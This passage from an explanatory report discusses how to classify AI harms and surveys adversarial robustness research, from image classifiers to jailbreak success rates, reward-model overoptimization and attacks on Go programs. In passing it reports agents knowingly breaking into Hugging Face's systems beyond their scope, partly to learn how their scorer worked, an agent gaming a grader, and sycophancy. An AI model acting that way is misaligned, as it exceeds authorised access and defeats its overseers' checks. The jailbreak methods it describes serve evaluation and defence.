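Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" to separate misalignment from mistakes, and they give it an unusually broad meaning. They call a system's behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. A factor counts if researchers could detect it in the model's internal activity with a probe, a small program trained for that purpose, even if the system cannot put it into words.

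An extrinsic reason is a circumstance that the system has no information about. In Shah and colleagues' example, an AI system makes a mistake by telling a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but has not said so. If the system had known about the funeral and made the joke because its training rewarded jokes of every kind, the reason would be intrinsic.

On this definition, a system can cause harm knowingly while honestly believing something false. Shah and colleagues imagine a share-trading system that is rewarded in training for making money and punished only when caught trading on inside information. The system might come to believe that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud. They count this as misalignment because the training caused it. They also count sycophancy and lending programs biased against minorities as misalignment, so the sycophantic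 GPT-4o update would qualify.

The definition's breadth has a practical purpose, since a developer can find and correct an intrinsic reason by examining the model and its training, whether or not the model is aware of it in any ordinary sense. But the definition also covers cases that hardly anyone would describe as knowing. For example, a driving system trained on dry roads might fail in snow. Shah and colleagues' examples don't settle whether the reason is intrinsic, because the gap is in the training data, or extrinsic, because the harm depends on the weather.

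How the 2026 incidents are classified depends heavily on what "knowingly" means. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted knowingly in both the ordinary sense and Shah and colleagues' sense, since many of them wrote that the attack was out of scope. Anthropic's internal research model had false information about its surroundings for most of its run, so its break-in was closest to a mistake. Mythos 5 had been given the same false information but explained away evidence that contradicted it, so the reasons for its behaviour were partly extrinsic and partly intrinsic. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, which makes its later actions the clearest case of misalignment among the three Anthropic models, at least in the two runs for which Anthropic reports no excuse.

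None of this shows that the agents had intentions in the way people do. A sceptic could say that they only produced text resembling the reasoning of someone with a plan. The case for security measures doesn't depend on the answer. A chess program may want nothing, but it selects moves that lead to a win, so a player who leaves the queen undefended will still lose it. For defence, it matters that a system selects actions that serve some end and switches to others when blocked. People can observe this by blocking one route and seeing what the system does next.

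The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" lie behind serious misbehaviour by agents, and how training and the conditions of use produced them. Companies can do this without settling whether the motives are real, by looking for whatever makes an agent's behaviour predictable in new situations and for the part of training that produced it.

A system that chooses actions to reach a goal is not always dangerous. A navigation app finds another route when someone closes a road, but nobody treats it as an intruder, because it can only suggest routes. The need for security measures grows with the range of actions a system can take and its skill at finding new ones. The boundary between a mistake and misalignment is therefore gradual, and an agent can cross it during a single task, as Anthropic's internal model might have done if it had continued after recognising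 that its target was real.

### Rival schemes compared

Two other well-known schemes deal with the system's part in causing harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, traces catastrophes to four sources: malicious use; an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them; organisational risks, in which human error and complex systems lead to disastrous accidents; and rogue AIs, which people cannot control.

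The other scheme comes from a review of other people's lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 documents. They ask three questions about the cause of each:

- **Entity:** did a person's decision or action cause it, or an AI system's?
- **Intent:** was it an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does it occur before or after deployment?

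Each question also has the answer "other", so there are 27 possible combinations. In the March 2026 edition, 1,480 of the descriptions, or 86 percent, contained enough information to be coded. By entity, 21 percent of the coded risks fall under "other", because they arise between people and AI systems or because the source did not make the cause clear. The remaining 79 percent are attributed to people alone or to AI systems alone. These shares measure how writers describe risks, not how often harm occurs or how serious it is. Slattery and colleagues warn that many risks come from human decisions and system behaviour together, a combination that the documents they reviewed rarely discuss.

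The table shows how each scheme classifies the Hugging Face break-in and how well the scheme meets three standards. A scheme is exclusive if no harm fits more than one group, and exhaustive if every harm fits at least one.

| Scheme | The Hugging Face break-in | Exclusive? | Exhaustive? | Useful for choosing a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, misuse and other harms | Accident | Not fully, because accidents and misuse can have structural causes | Yes, because "other" takes whatever remains | Partly: it tells apart faults and culprits, but not faults and systems that work round defences |
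| Shah and colleagues: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Misalignment | No, by their own account | No, by their own account | Yes: each area has its own main driver and its own kind of defence |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Organisational risks and rogue AIs, though the harm was far from catastrophic | No | No: it covers only catastrophes | Yes, for large risks: it points to criminals, competition, organisations or the technology |
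| Slattery and colleagues: entity, intent, timing | Caused by AI, before deployment; intent depends on whose goal counts | Yes, by rule | Only with the help of "other" | Little: it was built for comparing lists of risks |

The scheme of entity, intent and timing is the only one with mutually exclusive categories, because its rules allow one answer to each question. This makes it suitable for counting, but some cases are still hard to classify. The agents expected to get into Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI did not expect them to. The definition of intent does not specify whose goal matters, so two careful people could code the break-in differently. Even if they agreed on a code, OpenAI could not tell from it what to repair.

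Shah and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for an engineer, because it sorts harms by whether the defences have to withstand an adversary and who that adversary is. It leaves out some cases, such as a developer who uses an obedient model to commit a crime. Because its definition of misuse refers to a user, it also has no obvious place for prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Shah and colleagues also accept mixed cases, such as a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

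In the break-in, hundreds of agents worked together against Hugging Face, which made the harm worse but, by the single-actor test, did not make it even partly structural. Nearly all of the agents ran on the same prototype, and a single company, OpenAI, controlled every copy. OpenAI could have prevented the attack by training that model better or by stopping the test in June.

The Hugging Face break-in can be both an accident, because no person intended the harm, and a case of misalignment, because the system was working towards something its developer did not want. It is useful to keep both categories because each leads to measures that the other could miss. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes a faster and more centralised response to alarms, which would have helped even if the agents had been merely faulty. It also includes several independent controls for each security objective,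 on the assumption that agents will find a way past any single one.

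## What adversarial robustness is and how it is measured

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs chosen to make it fail. Ordinary tests measure the average case, but a defence against a persistent attacker has to hold in the worst case. For image classifiers, researchers have an exact definition of robustness and more than ten years of measurements. That definition doesn't fit language models well, so researchers measure how often attacks on them succeed and how much effort the attacks take.

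### Average loss and worst loss

Developers usually judge a classifier by its ordinary risk, which is its expected loss. Loss is a number for how bad an answer is. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, so the ordinary risk is just the error rate:

R(*f*) = E[ L(*f*(*x*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is its correct label, *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output and L is the loss. E is the average over the inputs the classifier is likely to receive.

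Adversarial risk is the expected worst loss when an attacker may alter each input first:

R_adv(*f*) = E[ max L(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ], taking the maximum over every change δ in the permitted set Δ

For each input, the attacker finds the permitted change that raises the model's loss the most, and this change can differ from one input to the next. The adversarial risk is the average of the resulting losses. The set of permitted changes, Δ, normally includes making no change, and in that case the adversarial risk is never lower than the ordinary risk.

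Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly, but for 30 of those 95 some permitted change to the photograph produces a wrong answer. Its ordinary risk is 0.05 and its adversarial risk is 0.35. Researchers more often report these results as an ordinary accuracy of 95 percent and a robust accuracy of 65 percent.

Researchers restrict Δ to changes that leave the correct answer the same. Without this restriction, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a classifier that correctly answered "dog" would be counted as wrong. For images, researchers commonly let the attacker shift every colour value by up to a fixed amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people usually find hard to notice. This limit is part of the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which readers need in order to interpret a robust accuracy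 figure.

### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why an attacker can do so much more damage than chance. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and that in one particular case the total is 5 above the threshold. This distance of 5 is the decision margin. The attacker may change every input by 0.1:

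1. All the weights are positive, so the worst direction is to lower every input.
2. Lowering one input by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
3. Lowering all 1,000 inputs lowers the total by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.
4. The total is now 5 below the threshold, so the answer flips to "no".

If each input instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total moves by about √1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.32 on average (the root mean square). The margin is about 16 times as large, and by a standard probability inequality, the chance of a flip is below 1 in 10⁵⁰. Even years of testing with random changes would almost certainly miss a weakness that an attacker could exploit at once.

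The worst-case movement grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the random movement grows only with the square root of that number. With 10 inputs, the attacker would cause about 3 times as much movement as random changes would, and with 1,000 inputs about 32 times as much. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

Neural networks have a similar weakness, even though they aren't linear. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, credits its discovery to Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and their colleagues. Szegedy's group reported in 2013 that slight changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. An input that an attacker chooses to make a model err is now called an adversarial example. Failures caused by distribution shift, such as a self-driving car's errors on a snowy road, are different because no attacker has searched for the conditions most likely to cause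 them.

### Training against the worst case

The best-known remedy is adversarial training. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace it to Goodfellow's group and to later work by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which appeared in 2017. It works as follows:

1. The developer takes a batch of labelled training images.
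2. For each image, a program searches for the permitted change that raises the model's loss the most.
3. The altered image keeps its correct label, because a slightly altered cat is still a cat.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it does better on the altered images, and the process starts again with the next batch.

Adversarial training is designed to lower R_adv instead of R, the quantity that ordinary training lowers. It does so only approximately, because the search may miss the worst change. Vassilev and colleagues note that a stronger search produces a more resilient model. The search also adds a lot of computation. If it takes ten steps, and each needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, adversarial training needs about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

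Vassilev and colleagues report that detecting adversarial examples in order to reject them has turned out to be about as difficult as classifying them correctly, and that researchers have bypassed many proposed detectors.

### Proving that no permitted change works

Testing a model with attacks can reveal weaknesses but cannot prove that there are none. If an attack flips the model's answer for 30 images, at least 30 are vulnerable, but a better attack might flip more. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified robustness methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change to a given input can alter the model's answer.

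For the linear classifier, the proof needs only arithmetic. Changing each input by at most *d* can move the total by at most 1,000 × 0.1 × *d*, or 100*d*. The margin is 5, so no change smaller than 0.05 per input can flip the answer. Neural networks have no such simple formula, so researchers use two main methods instead.

In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large, a small change to the original image cannot overturn it. When the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share *p* of the noisy copies (more than half) gets the majority answer, the guarantee covers every change whose total length is below

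*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ is a function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. In a picture with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, a change of that length could shift every value by about 3 steps on a 0-to-255 scale, or a few values by much more. In practice, the program estimates *p* from a sample, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

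Formal verification checks mathematically all the permitted changes to an input at once, without adding noise. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it requires a lot of computation, handles only some of the operations that networks use and has not scaled to today's large models.

A certificate shows that a model's answer stays the same for every change in the permitted set. The answer may still be wrong, so researchers count an image towards certified accuracy only if the model also classifies it correctly. The certificate doesn't cover changes outside the permitted set, so a classifier certified against faint noise may still fail when somebody rotates the picture.

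### What robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images. The linear example suggests why. The margin of 5 comes from 1,000 inputs, so each contributes 0.005 on average. With a weight of 0.1, a typical input is therefore only 0.05 on the correct side of neutral. Together, the 1,000 inputs give a reliable answer when their errors are random, but an attacker who can move each one by 0.1 can make them all favor the wrong answer. A robust classifier has to rely on inputs that differ by more than the attacker can change them, and it loses the information in the weaker inputs it ignores.

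Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Bunzel describes a theoretical analysis by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that finds the trade-off inherent, and later work arguing that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two aims.

The website RobustBench ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. The table shows the leading models on three of its tests, along with the best accuracy Bunzel lists for any ordinary model. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The ImageNet row comes from Bunzel.

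| Test | Permitted change to each colour value | Best ordinary model: accuracy | Leading robust model: ordinary accuracy | Leading robust model: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 | 99.50% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps of 255 | 96.08% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps of 255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-10 is an easy task by current standards, and the best ordinary model misclassifies only one image in 200. The leading robust model misclassifies more than a quarter of the images when an attacker is allowed to make changes that are hard to see. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have moved on to language models.

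The best ordinary models often have a different architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts) from the robust ones, so the table overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself. Bunzel therefore also compares robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture. He found exact matches for 90 of the 186 robust models he examined. These 90 lose an average of 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, depending on the test.

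For most of the other models, Bunzel uses a related architecture as a stand-in, which raises the largest average loss to 17.5 points, on CIFAR-100. This figure looks unreliable because the stand-in's accuracy for the leading CIFAR-100 model in his study works out to 95.34 percent, which is the accuracy he gives for the same stand-in on the much easier CIFAR-10. The exact matches may also understate the loss, because some robust models trained on extra data. The leader on CIFAR-10, for example, used 300 million additional synthetic images.

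Bunzel's figures also show that robust models now sacrifice less ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, their average ordinary accuracy rose from 62.6 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those from 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose only from 87.5 to 91.0 percent. This shows that early methods sacrificed more accuracy than necessary, but not whether the remaining gap can be closed.

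Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how the model is used. A company sorting holiday photographs has little to fear from attackers and would notice a ten-point drop in accuracy. If a program screens payments for fraud, somebody will certainly look for inputs that get through. Bunzel argues that developers need to know how much accuracy they would lose before they can decide, and that papers on robust models rarely report this.

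Robust accuracies also depend on which attacks are used. *RobustBench* (2021), the paper that introduced the site, describes the site's standard test as a fixed set of attacks and invites other researchers to design attacks for particular models. On CIFAR-10, one model scores 75.28 percent on the standard test, which would rank it first, but a further attack lowers its score to 73.10 percent, which ranks it second. The ImageNet figure in the table comes from the standard test alone, so it may be too high.

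That drop is small, but defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against attacks adapted to them. Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 such defences in a single study. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it. They acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, so many evaluations are less rigorous.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

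An attacker may want something other than a wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge, the stage at which the attack takes place, and other features. They treat predictive AI, which classifies things or estimates quantities, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. The table lists the four attacker goals they identify, with examples added for this report.

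| Goal | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To stop other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system | A rival makes a shop's chatbot so slow that customers give up |
| Integrity violation | To make the system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker | A thief gets a payment-screening program to approve a stolen card |
| Privacy compromise | To obtain restricted information about the model, its training data or material it can read | A stranger gets a model to reveal a patient's records |
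| Enabling misuse | To get round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use | A user gets a chatbot to help with a fraud that it should refuse |

The taxonomy lists enabling misuse as an attacker's goal only for generative AI. A program that tells cats from dogs has no dangerous abilities for its owner to restrict, but a general chatbot may have many. The goal covers any kind of misuse, because the same technique often gets past restrictions on very different subjects. A user who tricks a chatbot into helping with a fraud is both attacking the developer's system, which is a security problem, and misusing it.

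Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and can only use it as a customer would. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but testers often assume it to measure the worst case.

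The taxonomy also divides attacks between the training stage, when an attacker might tamper with the data or the model, and the deployment stage, when the trained model is in use. The formula for adversarial risk covers only the deployment stage, because the classifier *f* is fixed and the attacker can change only its inputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" more broadly, to mean the ability to withstand attacks at either stage.

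Real attackers don't always behave like the one in the formula. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial program that detects fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the program was uncertain about, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. Their creators used simple alterations rather than a mathematical search for the worst change. A model that resists the faintest changes may still fail against crude ones outside the permitted set, so high robust accuracy is only partial evidence of how well it will resist criminals.

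### From small changes to an attacker's budget

Language models have no natural equivalent of "8 steps of 255". They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies a tenth of the way from "open" to "closed". The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since removing "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

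*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives two reasons why the methods developed for images transfer poorly to language models. First, tokens are discrete. Second, a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a slight difference early on can lead to an entirely different answer. There is also usually no single correct answer to compare it with, since a model can refuse a request in thousands of acceptable ways.

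Maloyan proposes comparing the probabilities a model gives each possible next token before and after a small change to the input. This method reflects how language models work, but someone still has to decide which changes count as small.

An attacker also has less reason to keep changes small in a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user writes the whole message and has nobody to hide it from, whereas a person who alters a road sign wants drivers to see nothing unusual.

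When researchers let the attacker write anything at all, they limit the attacker's effort instead of the size of the change. They set a budget, such as ten messages, an hour of work or a certain amount of computing. Without a budget, a worst-case measure would not distinguish well between models. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. If so, nearly every model would fail completely, even though such a prompt is harder to find for some models than for others.

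### What an attack success rate depends on

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, under a stated budget, that produce the forbidden behaviour. In a typical test, researchers have a list of *N* requests that the model should refuse. They make one attempt at each request, and an attempt may use up to λ messages:

Attack success rate at budget λ = (number of requests for which the attack succeeds within λ messages) ÷ *N*

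The attack success rate can depend heavily on the attacker's budget. If each message has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the rate is 10 percent with a budget of one message, about 65 percent with ten and over 99.99 percent with 100. All three figures are correct, but a developer who reported only the first would give a misleading impression of the model.

The choice of attack matters as it does for images. Maloyan shows that an attack success rate estimates a model's vulnerability only to the family of attacks tested. A rate of 2 percent could mean that the model is robust or that the attacks were weak.

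Somebody also has to decide which answers count as successes, and researchers usually leave this to a program because there are thousands of answers to read. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much depends on that program. They sent 250 harmful requests to each of seven small language models and scored the same answers in different ways. For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was:

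- 40.8 percent according to a simple program that looked for typical phrases of refusal;
- 18.4 percent according to a language model that read each answer and counted it if it was at least partly harmful;
- 0.4 percent, or a single answer, if only the answers that this second judge rated fully harmful counted.

Much of the difference between the first two figures came from punctuation: the simple program recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of this model's refusals as successful attacks. The better judge isn't reliable either. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human ratings, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much less harm in the answers than the judge did. Their results are good evidence that an attack success rate means little unless readers know who or what judged the answers, but they are weak evidence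 about the seven models.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

A count of messages does not measure the attacker's computation, and some attacks do far more computation per message than others. In the June preprint *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the computation itself. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long rated a system by the work an intruder would have to do to break it. If an attack succeeds against one model at the first attempt and against another only at the tenth, both models have an attack success rate of 100 percent with a budget of ten messages, although the second is much harder to attack.

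Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for every token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. The researchers add up the operations for every step of an attack and average the totals over all the requests. Their main measure, compute to 50 percent risk, is the average computation per request at which the attack first succeeds for half of the requests. If the attack doesn't reach half within its budget, they record the measure as infinite.

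They tested ten models whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used two public lists of harmful requests, one of 200 and one of 100, and gave the attacker up to ten messages for each request. They repeated every test ten times, and another language model judged the answers.

The study compares three existing attacks. The first takes the most compute and needs access to the target's weights. The second takes less compute and uses a second language model. The third takes the least and uses ready-made templates. The table gives the results on the longer list of requests for two families of models. Each cell shows the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk, in trillions of operations, followed by the attack success rate with ten messages.

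| Model | Attack using the weights | Attack using a second model | Attack using templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7; 81% | 33.9; 97% | 13.4; 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 59.3; 100% | 11.2; 100% | 9.2; 100% |
| Tulu 3, after training on model answers | Not reached; 31% | Not reached; 42% | 52.4; 50% |
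| Tulu 3, after further training on preferences | 521.2; 52% | 79.9; 75% | 40.9; 67% |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 503.6; 54% | 72.4; 79% | 25.7; 90% |

Across the three Qwen2.5 models, greater size protects much more against the attack that uses the weights than against templates. The attack that uses the weights takes 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, and its success rate falls from 99 to 73 percent. With templates, the computation rises less than threefold and the success rate barely falls.

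Even the twentyfold increase overstates how much harder the larger model is to fool. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 15 times as much compute, regardless of how robust the model is. The number of steps needed probably rose by only about a third. The falling success rate is better evidence that increasing a model's size makes it somewhat more resistant to this attack.

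Niloy and Rahaman found no statistically significant link between size and robustness across the seven models they tested. The larger models tended to have lower attack success rates, but seven models are too few to distinguish a modest effect from chance, especially since five developers trained them in different ways.

The four versions of Tulu 3 all have 8 billion parameters and differ only in how much training they received. Every attack succeeds against the base model. Training it on examples of good answers makes it much more robust. Training it next to produce the answers people prefer makes it less robust, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards lowers its resistance to templates again. Templates succeed for 90 percent of the requests against the final version, which a developer would normally release, compared with 50 percent against the version trained only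 on examples of good answers.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later training included too few adversarial requests and gave too little weight to careful refusals, but they did not test this explanation. The developers of Tulu 3 also reported that safety declined over these stages. The pattern shows that testing an earlier version of a model can give false confidence in the final one, but it comes from one family of models, so later training may not always weaken safeguards.

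Safety training also had mixed effects. Against a version of another small model, Qwen3-4B, with extra safety training, the attack that uses a second model succeeded less often (75 percent instead of 98), but the attack that uses the weights succeeded more often (67 percent instead of 36). Ehghaghi and colleagues think the safety training used requests in natural language, which prepared the model poorly for the unnatural text that the weight-based attack produces. In the safety-trained model, the compute to 50 percent risk under the template attack also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so one overall figure can hide a subject on which a model is easy to exploit.

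The measure includes the judging model's computation, which is part of the researchers' test, not the attack. The absolute figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Given the judge's size and the text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, judging a single answer should take nearly 30 trillion operations, but some of their totals for a whole attack are below 10 trillion. The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to what an attacker pays, because the owner of a commercial chatbot pays to run the model, and someone attacking it over the internet may worry more about losing their account.

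Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small models, and they list unreliable automated judges as a limitation of their study. They also count every successful attack equally, whether or not the answer would help a criminal. None of their attacks was designed for a particular model's defences, so an attacker who adapted to those defences would probably need less computation than the table shows.

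## What adversarial robustness does for each category

Adversarial robustness most directly helps prevent misuse, because people who want to misuse a system try to get past its safeguards. It also helps prevent some accidents in which nobody attacks the system. It does much less to prevent other harms, most of which come from systems that work as designed.

### Safeguards that people try to defeat

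A safeguard that stops only people who don't try to evade it still burdens honest users. The filter described earlier blocks 80 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of legitimate ones. If misusers learned to disguise their requests so that the filter caught only 4 percent of them, it would still block 2 percent of legitimate requests, because honest users disguise nothing. Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio would fall from 40 to 2. With the same Value Ratio of 0.5, the product would fall from 20 to 1, meaning that the filter would destroy as much value as the harm it prevented.

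Developers can make a model's refusals more robust by training it against an attacker that keeps adapting. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a method that trains one language model to attack and another to defend. For one model, the training cut the success rate of an attack that writes readable prompts from 45.0 to 7.2 percent. The success rate of an attack that uses the model's weights fell less, from 61.6 to 25.3 percent, probably because the method concentrates on readable prompts. A developer might accept a 7.2 percent success rate for requests for insulting jokes, but not for requests for instructions for making a nerve agent.

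It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more as both use more computation. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models of many sizes on examples produced by an attack, then measured how much computation the attack needed to succeed against them. In a test on recognising spam, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the computation the attack needed, so the attack succeeded more often when both sides doubled theirs.

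The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models with adversarial training might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They extrapolate from models of up to about 12 billion parameters, tested mostly on sorting text into two groups.

### Reward models under pressure from training

In accidents, the training process can exploit a model's errors much as an attacker would. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a program that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Training makes highly scored answers more likely, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. This is similar to an attacker trying many inputs and keeping those that raise a classifier's loss, except that the inputs are the language model's own answers and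 nobody is trying to find the errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by their proxy scores and checked how the gold model rated them.

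In the simplest method, called best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As *n* grew, the gold score of the chosen answers first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

R = *d*(α − β*d*)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The distance *d* measures how far the chosen answers are from those the model would normally give. For best-of-*n*, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The coefficient α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. The gain is largest when *d* = α/(2β).

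If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 when the program chooses from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, reduces the gain to 0.66, although the proxy scores those answers higher. If β were 0.20, the gain would peak at 1.25, with about 1,400 answers. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise harder against them before the gold score fell.

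Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may give a high score to an answer that is far too long. The optimisation itself causes this distribution shift. Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. Choosing the highest score partly selects for lucky errors, which makes the real gain smaller than the proxy predicts, but under standard assumptions the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as an improvement in robustness.

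A simple way to avoid the problem would be to stop optimising before the gold score falls. In practice, developers have no gold score to watch, so they need to predict the safe amount. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examine how it depends on the amount of data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons between answers used to train the reward model, and K is the limit on how far training may move the language model, equal to *d*² in the previous formula. If K is much larger than log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks making the answers worse. The achievable gain grows only slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles log M, which raises the gain by about 41 percent.

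Aouad and colleagues derived this result for simplified answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. They also tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

Some training methods use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that too much optimisation also worsens their results. Another remedy is to collect new preferences during training and use them to update the reward model. This resembles adversarial training, because the new data include answers that the reward model misjudges. Gao and colleagues calculated that it should help but did not test it.

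All these experiments use another model in place of human judgement, so they miss the errors people make. Robustness protects a measure from optimisation but doesn't make it a good measure. A reward model could predict users' ratings perfectly and still favour flattery if users like it, as happened with GPT-4o.

The same pressure acts on any program that grades a model in training, such as a set of tests for computer code. OpenAI's grader rewarded an agent for reproducing a program that the agent had copied. The pressure also acts on a monitor if the developer trains the system to avoid the monitor's warnings, so Shah and colleagues advise caution about such training.

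Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. OpenAI's agents came closer to deliberate manipulation in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how their scorer worked. A grader for such systems has to withstand a deliberate search for its weaknesses, as well as selection for high scores that exploits them unintentionally.

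### Superhuman skill and simple defeats in Go

The board game Go is a good test of whether models become robust as they become more capable, because computers play it far better than people and Go programs learn by playing against an opponent. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no direct access to the weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

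The first adversary played a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, and tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another adversary, which found what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

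KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions per move it is much stronger than any human, but the cyclic attack beat it in 97 percent of games. At 10 million positions, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attack still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

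The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack from its games and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

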